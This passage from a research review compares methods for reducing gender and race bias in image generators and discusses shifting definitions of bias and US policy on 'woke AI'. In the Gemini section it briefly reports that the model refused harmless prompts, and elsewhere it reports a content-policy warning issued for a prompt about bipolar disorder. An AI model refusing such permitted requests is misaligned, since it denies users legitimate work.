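With DeAR, SDXL generated people of almost only one gender, even when the prompt specified the other. This is little evidence of how well DeAR works on image encoders, its intended use. Jung and colleagues used the settings from the original paper, which Seth and colleagues had chosen for image encoders, and Jung and colleagues report that the training is sensitive to such settings.

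SFID mainly helped SDXL and CoDi follow explicit requests. When the prompt names a gender, the version in the table fills the selected coordinates with values typical of that gender. On neutral prompts, SFID hardly changed the gender balance. The drop on SDXL from 83.3% to 81.6% is 14 images out of 830, which could be chance. SPD's drop to 78.7% is probably real, but it is small compared with the drop to about 62% that a perfectly balanced model would show with ten images per occupation.

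Lian and colleagues tested SFID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 images for each of 34 occupations. The average parity distance for gender fell from 0.48 to 0.41, or from about an 84/16 split to 79/21. On the five most skewed occupations, whose images people labelled by hand, it fell from 0.59 to 0.29.

In this test, however, SFID made the model worse at following explicit requests. The CLIPScore for prompts that named a gender fell from 32.8 to 22.6. On the five lowest-scoring prompts, the share of images with the requested gender fell from 75% to 67%. Jung and colleagues had found the opposite on SDXL and CoDi. Selecting the five worst prompts may explain part of the disagreement, and Lian and colleagues may not have used the version of SFID that restores the requested gender.

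## Which fixes work best, and what do they cost?

*LightFair* has the widest comparison under one setup, testing methods from all four places of intervention on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It used the prompt "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person" and its equivalents for a CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher, with 100 images for each, and repeated the evaluation five times. DeAR, the image residual, scored exactly the same as the unmodified model, as expected, because it corrects an encoder that Stable Diffusion doesn't use.

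In the table, a skew of zero means equal shares. The aesthetic score comes from a program that predicts how people would rate a picture, and higher is better. EntiGen is a baseline that adds a request for diverse people to the prompt. A dash means no measurement.

| Method | Place and part changed | Data or labels needed | Training (seconds per iteration) | Generation (seconds per step) | Gender skew | Race skew | Aesthetic score |
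|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | – | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4.78 |
| EntiGen | Prompt text | None | – | – | 0.46 | 0.37 | 4.53 |
| Fair Diffusion | Backbone: noise prediction | List of prompts to correct | – | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 4.57 |
| UCE | Backbone: cross-attention | Generated images, classifier | 10.8 | 0.066 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 4.71 |
| TIME | Backbone: cross-attention | Generated images, classifier | – | – | 0.65 | 0.39 | 4.45 |
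| MIST | Backbone: cross-attention | Generated images, classifier | – | – | 0.39 | 0.26 | 4.69 |
| *Balancing Act* | Backbone: bottleneck | Labels from a classifier | 3.0 | 0.138 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 4.71 |
| Shen and colleagues | Text encoder and backbone: adapters | Generated images, face classifier, real faces | 14.4 | 0.070 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 4.38 |
| Fair Mapping | Text encoder: added linear layers | Prompts only | 3.6 | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 4.34 |
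| SANER | Text encoder: added network | Captioned photographs | – | – | 0.52 | 0.45 | 4.53 |
| *LightFair* | Text encoder: adapter | Generated images of each category | 2.4 | 0.063 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 4.79 |
| ITI-GEN | Prompt embedding: new tokens | Photographs of each category | – | – | 0.39 | 0.31 | 4.36 |
| DeAR | Image representation: residual | Labelled face photographs | – | – | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4.78 |

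(The 18.3 million trained parameters listed for Shen and colleagues' method fit adapters on both the text encoder and the U-Net, so this is probably the version that trains both.)

The best methods other than LightFair are hard to distinguish by their bias scores. MIST edits cross-attention, *Balancing Act* steers the bottleneck, ITI-GEN adds tokens and Shen and colleagues train adapters, but all four end with a gender skew between 0.38 and 0.41, and their scores varied by 0.05 to 0.07 across the repeats. LightFair's skew was lower, at 0.30, but it varied by 0.08, so its lead could partly be chance, and on race it is level with Shen and colleagues. The methods differ more clearly in image quality. ITI-GEN and the adapters of Shen and colleagues lowered the aesthetic score by about 0.4, while MIST, *Balancing Act* and LightFair hardly changed it.

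EntiGen, which adds a sentence to the prompt and needs no training, matched Fair Mapping on gender. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the team ran only four methods, EntiGen lowered the gender skew from 0.85 to 0.42. LightFair lowered it to 0.33 and Chuang and colleagues' projection to 0.43, while UCE raised it to 0.90. A trained fix should at least reduce bias more than an added sentence does, but several barely do.

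### Training costs and running costs

*LightFair* claims to work "at just 1/4 of the training burden". That is true compared with UCE, which takes 10.8 seconds per iteration to LightFair's 2.4, and with Shen and colleagues' method, which takes even longer. But LightFair's iterations are only a third shorter than Fair Mapping's and a fifth shorter than *Balancing Act*'s.

The cost table's figure for UCE is also doubtful. It lists 860 million trainable parameters, about the size of the whole U-Net, but UCE changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. UCE computes these matrices from a formula, so it has no training iterations in the usual sense, and it spends most of its time generating images to check the result.

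A method's total time depends on the number of iterations and the time spent preparing data, as well as the seconds per iteration. LightFair trains for 160 epochs and first needs generated pictures of every category. Other papers report total times, but on different hardware, so only large differences between them are informative. An edit with TIME takes about 0.4 seconds and a set of ITI-GEN tokens about five minutes, while Text Embedding Steering adds 34 seconds to every picture.

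Extra computing time during generation matters more for a busy service because it recurs with every image. UCE adds no computation during generation, so its 0.066 seconds per step should be close to the original model's speed. Compared with UCE, LightFair, Fair Mapping and the adapters add no noticeable time. Fair Diffusion takes about 80% longer per step, and *Balancing Act* takes about twice as long. For a 50-step image, *Balancing Act* would add 3.6 seconds, or about 100 hours of computing over 100,000 images.

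### Results on diffusion transformers

For newer models, the best comparison under one setup is by Chen and colleagues, who tested their own method, FairFlow, against four others on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The others include BiasNeuron, which fine-tunes the neurons most closely tied to a group, and Weak Guidance, the shift to the end of the prompt that Kim, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024. The fairness score is 0 when every image shows the same group and 1 when all groups appear equally often. Image quality is a predicted rating, averaged across corrections for gender, race and both together.

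| Method | Place | FLUX.1: gender | FLUX.1: race | SD 3: gender | SD 3: race | SD 3: image quality | SD 3: seconds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.75 | – |
| Fair Diffusion | Noise prediction | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 6.002 |
| BiasNeuron | Backbone weights | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.74 | – |
| FairImagen | Prompt embedding | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 3.240 |
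| Weak Guidance | Prompt embedding | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.166 |
| FairFlow | Selected backbone layers | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.056 |

FairFlow has the best overall balance of fairness and quality here, and it adds the least time. Fair Diffusion scored slightly higher on gender fairness with Stable Diffusion 3, but it ruined the images. The ranking of the other methods depends on the model. For gender, Weak Guidance did twice as well as Fair Diffusion on FLUX.1 but less than half as well on Stable Diffusion 3.

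FairFlow's 0.056 seconds do not include preparation. Training its vectors takes 30 epochs on FLUX.1 and 100 on Stable Diffusion 3, and each step runs the backbone three times. FairImagen's 3.24 seconds are surprisingly long for a method that mainly multiplies the prompt embedding by a matrix. That time may include setup that a real service would do only once.

LightFair also reports a test on a version of Stable Diffusion with a diffusion transformer. The gender skew fell only from 0.33 to 0.29, a change smaller than the variation between repeats in the paper's main test. So it is not yet clear that the method works on this architecture.

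### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

Rival teams have rerun UCE with very different results. In its own paper, UCE lowered the gender score from 0.67 to 0.22. In the Entanglement-Free Attention study, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.34. In the LightFair test, the skew rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78. Differences in prompts may explain much of this variation, because UCE tunes its edit on particular prompts, and the Entanglement-Free Attention study found that the effect weakened when the prompt included a background.

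FairImagen produced very different gains in two studies that used the same evaluation. Fu and colleagues reported that it raised the gender score on Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.17 to 0.56. Chen and colleagues, using the same formula and labelling program, measured a rise from 0.11 to only 0.17. They generated six images per occupation instead of twelve, but that should lower such a score by only a few hundredths. The settings are a more likely cause, because Fu and colleagues tuned every method on 20 development occupations, and FairImagen's effect depends heavily on how much noise it adds and how many directions it keeps.

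ITI-GEN was among the better methods in the LightFair test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but among the weaker ones in Fu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.

In all three comparisons, the authors' own method came out best overall, apart from the baseline in which Fu and colleagues named the group in the prompt. This can happen without bad faith, because authors know how to tune their own method and they choose the prompts, models and measures. They may also have to guess how a rival method works. LightFair's team found no official code for Fair Mapping, MIST, SANER and one other method, so they rebuilt all four from the papers. A rebuilt method isn't always worse. Fair Mapping removed 37% of the gender skew in LightFair's test, compared with 20% for occupations in its own paper.

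Independent replications, such as Gallo Fernández and colleagues' study of ITI-GEN, are rare.

Human ratings could provide a check that doesn't depend on a classifier. LightFair's team asked 30 people to rate images from five models for fairness on a five-point scale. LightFair averaged 4.3 and Fair Mapping 3.8. The method of Shen and colleagues averaged 3.2, although it had less measured skew than Fair Mapping. However, the raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16), so these averages are weak evidence for any ranking.

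### How sampling settings change the result

A model's bias also depends on the settings used to generate images. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps between 6 and 250. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Each setting had between several hundred and several thousand usable images, so chance can't explain the difference. The skew kept growing with more steps, even though image quality stopped improving early.

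Researchers studied guidance on small models that they had trained on deliberately skewed data, such as faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. Stronger guidance increased the skew in the output, which was below that of the training data with weak guidance and few steps but rose above it with strong guidance. Whether a model amplifies the bias in its data therefore depends partly on the settings.

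Roos and colleagues suggest that using few denoising steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some images away from the most typical result, and that later steps repair these images without returning them to the majority. They also found that adding fresh noise during denoising increased the skew, but only while the relevant features were forming. They hypothesize that a random jump is more likely to land on a path towards the majority because there are more such paths, but their experiments don't test this directly.

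To compare fixes, researchers need to run the original and corrected models with the same sampler, number of steps and guidance scale. Otherwise, part of the measured improvement may come from those settings. Roos and colleagues tested only uncorrected models. They think changing the settings could complement other fixes, but found that it can't remove the skew entirely.

### Where does the bias sit?

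The papers on these methods also differ on where the bias comes from. *LightFair* argues that the text encoder introduces it and the backbone amplifies it. TIME and UCE treat cross-attention as the place where the assumptions attached to a word enter the image. Zaleska and colleagues found that self-attention determines attributes that the prompt doesn't specify, and Chen and colleagues trace bias to a few transformer layers.

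Most of these claims concern different models and measurements. *LightFair* compares distances between vectors in CLIP space. Zaleska and colleagues predicted gender from activations inside a U-Net and then changed those activations. Their contrast between self-attention and cross-attention doesn't apply to FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3, which use a single operation for both.

After finding the most influential layers by causal tracing, Chen and colleagues examined what those layers do. They measured how strongly a layer draws on a word by multiplying the attention from each image position to the word by the length of the word's value vector. Layer 18 of FLUX.1 and layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3 drew most strongly on words such as "female". Layer 54 of FLUX.1 and the layers from 19 onwards in Stable Diffusion 3 mainly spread information across the picture. Layer 26 of FLUX.1 fits this pattern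 less well, because it affected the picture but showed little attention activity. Chen and colleagues suspect that its effect comes from the feed-forward parts of the network.

All these prompts named the attribute, so the analysis shows where a stated gender takes effect. This may not be where the model assigns a gender when the prompt says only "a doctor". In FairFlow, steering random layers achieved most of the improvement, which suggests that control is less concentrated than the analysis implies.

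*LightFair*'s claim about the text encoder is the easiest to challenge. *LightFair* points out that the backbone shows little bias when the prompt names a gender. This shows only that the backbone can follow an instruction, not how it behaves when the prompt leaves gender open. Other experiments suggest that the backbone has defaults of its own. When Chuang and colleagues' method made the text vectors nearly neutral, older versions of Stable Diffusion drew almost only one gender. FLUX.2 tends to draw women when it has no prompt.

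A fix can work without acting where the bias began, because a correction at one step of generation can offset a skew from another. This would explain why Shen and colleagues got almost the same gender score from training the text encoder, the U-Net or a few prompt vectors, and why methods that change different parts of the model reach similar results in the LightFair test. Combining fixes can help further. LightFair alone left a gender skew of 0.30, but adding the U-Net trained by Shen and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.23, which is evidence that both the text encoder and the U-Net contribute to the skew. Adding UCE's edited U-Net instead brought no benefit, leaving a skew of 0.31.

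LightFair leaves the first quarter of denoising uncorrected, while FairFlow acts only in roughly the first 30%. These schedules seem to conflict, but the same point on the time scale can mean a different amount of noise in the two kinds of model, and none of these studies tested both schedules on one model.

### Do the gains hold beyond portraits of one worker?

LightFair tested its corrected models on prompts for two or three people in the same occupation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender skew fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with two people and from 0.46 to 0.30 with three. On version 2.1, it fell only from 0.65 to 0.54 with two people and from 0.70 to 0.62 with three. Those are reductions of 17% and 11%, compared with 61% for single portraits on the same version.

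Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow somewhat more broadly, using 50 prompts for complex scenes written with Google's Gemini 3. FairFlow still improved the balance of groups and preserved quality much better than Fair Diffusion. They also tested it on 200 everyday captions unrelated to bias. On Stable Diffusion 3, a combined score for quality and prompt-matching stayed at 99% or more of the original when FairFlow corrected for gender or race alone, but dropped to 94% when it corrected for both.

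Two studies from 2026 show why a wider range of tests is necessary, although both examined only unrepaired models. The first, *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), covered 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and some added an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. The researchers generated 66,240 images with FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, and used a vision-language model to describe each image by 30 attributes.

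The unrelated surroundings changed the scene and the camera framing but did little to the person. Signs of gender and other demographic traits, typical clothes and tools of the trade remained common in all three conditions. To measure how far one label dominates an attribute, Kolli and colleagues use

1 − H / log(number of labels)

where H is the entropy of the labels. The score is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when every image has the same one. With unrelated surroundings, it rose by 0.047. This figure pools all the occupations, so it means that pictures of different workers became more alike, and not necessarily that each occupation became more stereotyped.

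The second score measures whether a particular label persists across the three conditions. It divides the label's share in percent by one plus the range of that share in percentage points. The label "female" for dancers scored the maximum of 100 on three models and 19.7 on FLUX.1. This gap could reflect a small difference in output, since a model that draws women in 98% of images, with a range of four points, would score about 19.6. The score is therefore better for identifying completely fixed associations than for comparing models.

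The second study, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), compared bias in single photographs with bias in stories. It used 140 prompts from BBG, an existing test of social bias in written text. Each prompt describes two people who differ in, for example, age, religion or disability, without saying which of them did the thing described. The researchers asked for each situation as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, in English and Korean, and judged by hand whether each result followed the stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photographs, 35.5% of storyboards and 44.1% of comics.

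Much of this increase occurs because a story forces the model to either follow or reverse the stereotype. With English prompts, GPT Image 2 followed the stereotype in 18% of photographs and stayed neutral in 68%, leaving about 15% that reversed it. In comics, 40% followed the stereotype, 16% were neutral and about 43% reversed it. Among images that weren't neutral, about half followed the stereotype in both formats. With Korean prompts, however, 49% of comics followed the stereotype and 37% reversed it.

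Comics can also contain a kind of bias that counting people would miss, so a model could show groups in balanced proportions and still have it. In one scenario, a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help someone. The comics showed the truck driver as confused or incompetent, but the optometrist as too busy.

FLUX.1-dev and SDXL had stereotype rates near zero in this study, but Park and colleagues attribute this to poor prompt-following. Together, the two models gave neutral results 93.6% of the time because they often left out the details needed for a judgment. Researchers develop most fixes on open models like these because the fixes need access to a model's internal parts. A storyboard test of a repaired open model would therefore first need to show that the model can depict the story.

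### What a proper benchmark would need

Smith and colleagues conclude that the field has no standard benchmark for fixes, and that improvised measures can hide damage elsewhere. They propose that a benchmark evaluate five things together:

1. how much the fix reduces bias, measured against a defined target
2. image quality
3. how well images follow their prompts
4. whether the fix works for concepts it has not seen
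5. unwanted side effects.

*LightFair* measures the first three thoroughly, with ten scores, but its main test has only six occupations. Chen and colleagues cover all five to some extent. They developed FairFlow on 30 occupations, tested it on 100 others, and checked unrelated captions for side effects. They are weakest on the first item, because six images per occupation are too few to show whether any one occupation is balanced. The list should also include cost, since Smith and colleagues themselves describe a tension between what works and what is feasible.

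Such a benchmark also needs working code for the methods it compares. Smith and colleagues describe a "reproducibility crisis" and cite two important methods without available code: SANER, which LightFair's team had to rebuild, and the prompt-embedding method that Chen and colleagues tested as Weak Guidance.

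## Why do definitions of bias change?

The comparisons so far keep the definition of bias fixed, usually with equal shares of two genders or a few races as the target. But all four parts of the definition have changed within a few years: the attributes, the categories, the target distribution and the prompts it applies to. Some changes came from research and others from politics, and people still disagree about most of them.

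### New attributes

Early research on bias in text-to-image models mostly studied how they depict gender in different occupations. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 32 covered gender, and 23 of those looked at occupations. Only six covered geo-cultural bias, such as a tendency to show Western people and places when the prompt names no country. The survey had categories for gender, skin tone and geo-culture, but none for age or disability.

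In 2026, Smith and colleagues cited interviews and focus groups in which people raised age, disability, class and culture as well as gender and race. Benchmarks also now cover more attributes, including age in *BiasIG* and religion and disability in the storyboard test by Park, Min and colleagues.

A new attribute can also change what kind of problem counts as bias. Complaints about gender are usually about how often each gender appears. Mack and colleagues (2024), in *"They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair"*, held eight focus groups with 25 people with disabilities, who objected that models reduced each disability to a stock image. Showing wheelchair users more often would not fix this. Smith and colleagues also cite a case from this study in which a system responded to the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a content policy warning. They call this censorship bias, and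 no target distribution can correct it, because a target distribution only sets each group's share of the images that the system generates.

They also list composition bias. Given the prompt "boy feeding woman", a model may draw a woman feeding a boy. The correct and reversed pictures each contain one male and one female, so their parity distance would be the same.

### New categories

Few studies go beyond two genders, partly because classifiers fail to represent transgender people. One paper in the 2024 survey points out this problem and avoids it by counting visible items, such as trousers, and comparing how often they appear when the prompt names a gender and when it doesn't.

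*Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) describes how the US government has substantially changed its race categories since the first census in 1790. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets standards for federal statistics, issued the latest revision on 28 March 2024. It combined the separate questions on race and ethnicity, required more detailed answers and added a Middle Eastern and North African category, according to *What Updates to OMB’s Race/Ethnicity Standards Mean for the Census Bureau* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024). Until then, federal surveys had counted people of Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origin as white, and community groups had long campaigned to change this.

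The revised standard is formally in force, but agencies have been slow to apply it:

- In September 2025, OMB (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their plans for the change, and later OMB (2026) extended this to March 2027.
- The deadline for federal surveys to comply moved from March to September 2029, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Slowrolls Census Effort To Accurately Count Non-White Americans*.
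- The Census Bureau dropped the new question from its 2027 American Community Survey, as the same outlet reported in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.
- In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census altogether (Michigan Public, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026).

Meguerditchian (2026) concludes in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* that nobody knows whether or when the changes will take effect.

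FairFace, the classifier in many of the studies above, already has a Middle Eastern category. A developer can therefore count Middle Eastern people in generated images but has no official figure to compare the count with. An estimate based on ancestry alone gives 3.1 million people in 2024, while one that also uses race, birthplace, language and family relationships gives 5.2 million. These are 0.9% and 1.5% of a population of about 340 million. If FairFace's seven race categories appeared equally often, Middle Eastern people would make up 14% of the people in the images.

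The last figure shows how much equal shares depend on the list of categories. Park, Lee and colleagues used four races in their test of Entanglement-Free Attention, so the target for Black people was 25%. With FairFace's seven categories, it would be 14%. The combined target for Asian people would rise from 25% to 29%, because FairFace divides them into East Asian and Southeast Asian. Under this rule, splitting one category lowers the target for every other group.

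Some researchers measure skin tone instead of race. The older Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, has six types, and the newer Monk scale has ten tones chosen to cover a wider range of complexions. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use skin tone because it is visible in a picture, whereas nobody can reliably read race from appearance. Their program crops each face and computes a skin-tone value from its colours. But labour statistics are broken down by race, so they still have to use racial labels in the prompts to match those statistics. People of one race can have very different skin tones, so Nizam and Davis don't claim that meeting a racial target produces any particular mix of tones.

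### Moving targets

A target based on labour statistics has to change when they do. According to the Census Bureau, men made up 2.7% of registered nurses in the United States in 1970 and 9.6% in 2011. By 2023 the share was about 13%. For 100 pictures of nurses, the target would have been about 97 women in 1970, 90 in 2011 and 87 in 2023.

This drift is small compared with the margin of error of most tests. Between 2011 and 2023, the target for nurses moved by about three percentage points, while the margin of error for 100 images is nearly seven. Switching to a different kind of target has a much larger effect. A model that matched the 2023 figure exactly would have a parity distance of 0.52 from a 50/50 target.

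The same happens with race. In an example from Nizam and Davis, a language model gave shares for doctors of 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Images that matched these shares exactly would be 0.37 away from equal shares of the four groups.

Statistics also differ by country, but a model usually serves users in many countries with the same weights. Nizam and Davis let the user choose national figures, worldwide figures, equal shares or a custom target. They don't say which is right, because people may reasonably disagree.

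### Historical and specific prompts

The best-known dispute about bias in generated images was about which prompts a target applied to. In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate images of people. Users were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Within about three weeks of adding the feature, Google paused the generation of people, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and it explained itself the next day.

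Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts.

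Raghavan kept the aim of showing a range of people, but said it should not apply to prompts that name a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or to prompts about particular historical or cultural contexts. Google began allowing pictures of people again in August 2024, with a newer image model.

Prompts that name a group are the easier exception. EquiSteer's gate handles them, but Fair Diffusion does not. Historical prompts are harder because no word in "a Viking" or "a German soldier in 1943" names a race, so a filter would need information about the period.

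A fix would also often need a separate target for historical prompts, rather than just switching the target off. Some scientists in the 1920s were women, so showing half women or no women for "a scientist in the 1920s" would be inaccurate. Good figures for setting that target may not exist.

In his account, Raghavan doesn't say which part of the system Google had tuned, so the episode isn't evidence for or against correcting the backbone, the text encoder or the prompt. Any of these fixes would have produced historically false pictures if it had applied equal demographic shares to every prompt.

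### The US order on "woke AI"

Seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order that cited the same kinds of pictures as evidence, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It describes "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people. The order includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in its description of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in AI.

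Most of the studies above treat skewed demographic shares as bias and changing those shares as the remedy, but under the order, changing them can itself count as bias.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, but it doesn't restrict what companies may sell to others. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them. This exception seems to permit a target that the user sets, and perhaps one that the developer publishes, but a hidden target would be riskier.

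The order's leading example came from image generators, but its binding part applies to language models, defined as models that generate "natural-language responses", so it mostly excludes image generators. OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to apply his guidance to image generators "where practicable". For language models, agencies must obtain the vendor's usage policy, technical summaries, user guides and a way to report violations. They may also ask for bias test results and ask about any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. His guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing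 contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard contract clause. The March 2026 version named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma (Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the clause could conflict with state law, because states increasingly require companies to test their systems for demographic bias, and the federal government might treat such testing as prohibited ideological content.

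GSA softened the final version of its AI acquisitions clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. GSA cut most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman thought the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was.

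The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this "could mean very different things to different people". The clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It could therefore apply to a chatbot that also draws pictures. Formal rulemaking has not yet taken place.

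In a memo of 20 October 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for enforcing the principles and told them that compliance is mandatory, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Neither the order nor Vought's guidance gives a target distribution for an open prompt such as "a nurse". An unmodified model can be inaccurate, as in one of the tests above, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew almost no male nurses. An official who takes accuracy to mean agreement with statistics would have a reason to ask for a correction, while one who takes neutrality to mean that developers shouldn't adjust representation would have a reason to forbid it.

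### What makes a picture fair?

These changes reflect at least four ideas of fairness: equal shares, fidelity to statistics, fidelity to the prompt, and choice by the people depicted. The first two conflict directly because each sets a target for prompts that leave an attribute unspecified. Fidelity to the prompt mainly determines which prompts the target should cover. The case for letting the people depicted decide is strongest on how they are portrayed and which categories are used.

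Supporters of equal shares can point to user studies, cited by Smith and colleagues, in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in the real world. If pictures of engineers influence who expects to become one, then copying today's imbalance helps to preserve it. Equal shares also work for prompts such as "a smiling person", for which no statistics exist. But the user studies also support matching real-world shares, because a set of pictures in which half the nurses are men would give viewers a false idea of nursing.

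Fidelity to statistics avoids that error but depends on figures that a government may define badly, delay or stop collecting. It can also leave small groups out of most sets of pictures. If Middle Eastern people have a target of 1.5%, a set of ten pictures will include none of them 86% of the time. Most users look at only a few pictures, and it would take about a thousand for the shares to match the targets.

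Hardly anyone disputes that a model should follow a prompt that specifies attributes such as gender, although models often fail to. The prompt "a doctor" leaves these attributes open, so following it doesn't determine who the images should show. Leaving the model's output as it is would still reflect developers' choices, because the default guidance scale they pick affects the gender balance.

The argument for letting the people depicted decide what counts as bias is that they know which categories fit them and which portrayals demean them. The campaign for a Middle Eastern and North African category is an example from outside AI. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri and colleagues (2023) asked people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh about generated images of their own cultures. The participants described failures that reproduced an outsider's view of South Asia. A fix that balances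 American race categories would miss this problem, because the model could generate the right number of South Asian people and still show them all through the same clichés.

Such studies reveal more about what people object to than about what shares they would choose. They involve small groups and don't ask people in several countries the same question about targets, so the evidence that preferences differ by place is stronger for portrayal than for shares. Members of a group also disagree with one another. The disabled participants in Mack and colleagues' study had conflicting views on how models should represent them, and Americans differ on whether their government should ask about race at all. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so no group can choose its own without changing another's.

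## What must be redone when the definition changes?

Sakurai and Sato argue that retraining part of the model is a poor long-term remedy for bias, because the work "must be repeated whenever societal notions of bias evolve". They give one example for each place a method can intervene: reweighted training for the diffusion backbone, SANER for the text encoder, ITI-GEN for the prompt embedding and DeAR for the image representation. Their experiments include only methods that need no training, so they don't test this claim by updating any of the four.

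How much must be redone depends more on where a fix stores its definition of bias than on which part of the model it changes.

### Where each fix keeps the definition

- Reference images: reweighted training copies the makeup of one reference set, which settles the attributes, the categories and the shares all at once. ITI-GEN also learns from photographs, but it uses a separate group of them for each category.
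- Labels and classifier outputs: DeAR's classifier can distinguish only the categories that its training photographs have labels for.
- Word lists: SANER needs to know which words to swap, such as "woman", "man" and "person".
- A ratio used in training or editing: Shen and colleagues put the target into the loss, and UCE takes it as an input to its editing loop. In both cases the result ends up in the weights.
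- A ratio chosen at generation: ITI-GEN, DebiasDiff and Fair Diffusion pick a category for each image, so the ratio is a setting in the software.

Gandikota and colleagues based UCE's racial categories on the US federal standards of the time and list them as White, Black, American Indian, Native American and Asian. ("American Indian" and "Native American" usually mean the same people, so equal shares of the five names would give that group 40%.) The 2024 revision of the standards added a Middle Eastern and North African category. To update UCE, a developer would add a name to the list, set new ratios and run the loop again, generating and labelling new images in each round for every occupation that has not yet reached its target. CLIP would also have to recognise the new category, although Gandikota and colleagues already considered automatic race labels too unreliable to report.

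### Four changes and four fixes

The table shows what each kind of change requires for the four methods that Sakurai and Sato name.

| Change | Reweighted training (backbone) | SANER (text encoder) | ITI-GEN (prompt embedding) | DeAR (image representation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ratio | New mix of reference images; retrain the discriminator and the model | No setting for a ratio; change the loss and retrain | Draw the existing tokens in new proportions | No setting for a ratio; change the loss and retrain |
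| New category | Add images of the category; retrain both | Add words for the category; retrain the added network | Collect about 25 photographs; retrain that attribute's tokens | Label photographs; retrain the classifier and the residual |
| New attribute | Balance the reference set for it too; retrain both | Write new word lists; retrain the added network | Collect about 25 photographs per category; train new tokens | Label photographs; add a classifier output; retrain the residual |
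| New exception | Use the original weights for that prompt | Skip the added network | Leave out the tokens | Use the uncorrected image vector |

Sakurai and Sato's claim holds for every new category and attribute. It also holds for a new ratio with reweighted training, but not with ITI-GEN. Zhang and colleagues train separate tokens for each category, so someone who wants 60% women instead of 50% only has to use the "woman" tokens more often.

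The draw may need a small correction, because tokens don't always produce the intended category. If d is the share of images that get the "woman" tokens, then

share of women = d · a + (1 − d) · b

where a is how often those tokens produce a woman and b is how often the "man" tokens do. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.01, a target of 60% requires d = 0.63. If a were only 0.55, no draw could reach 60%, and the developer would have to train better tokens.

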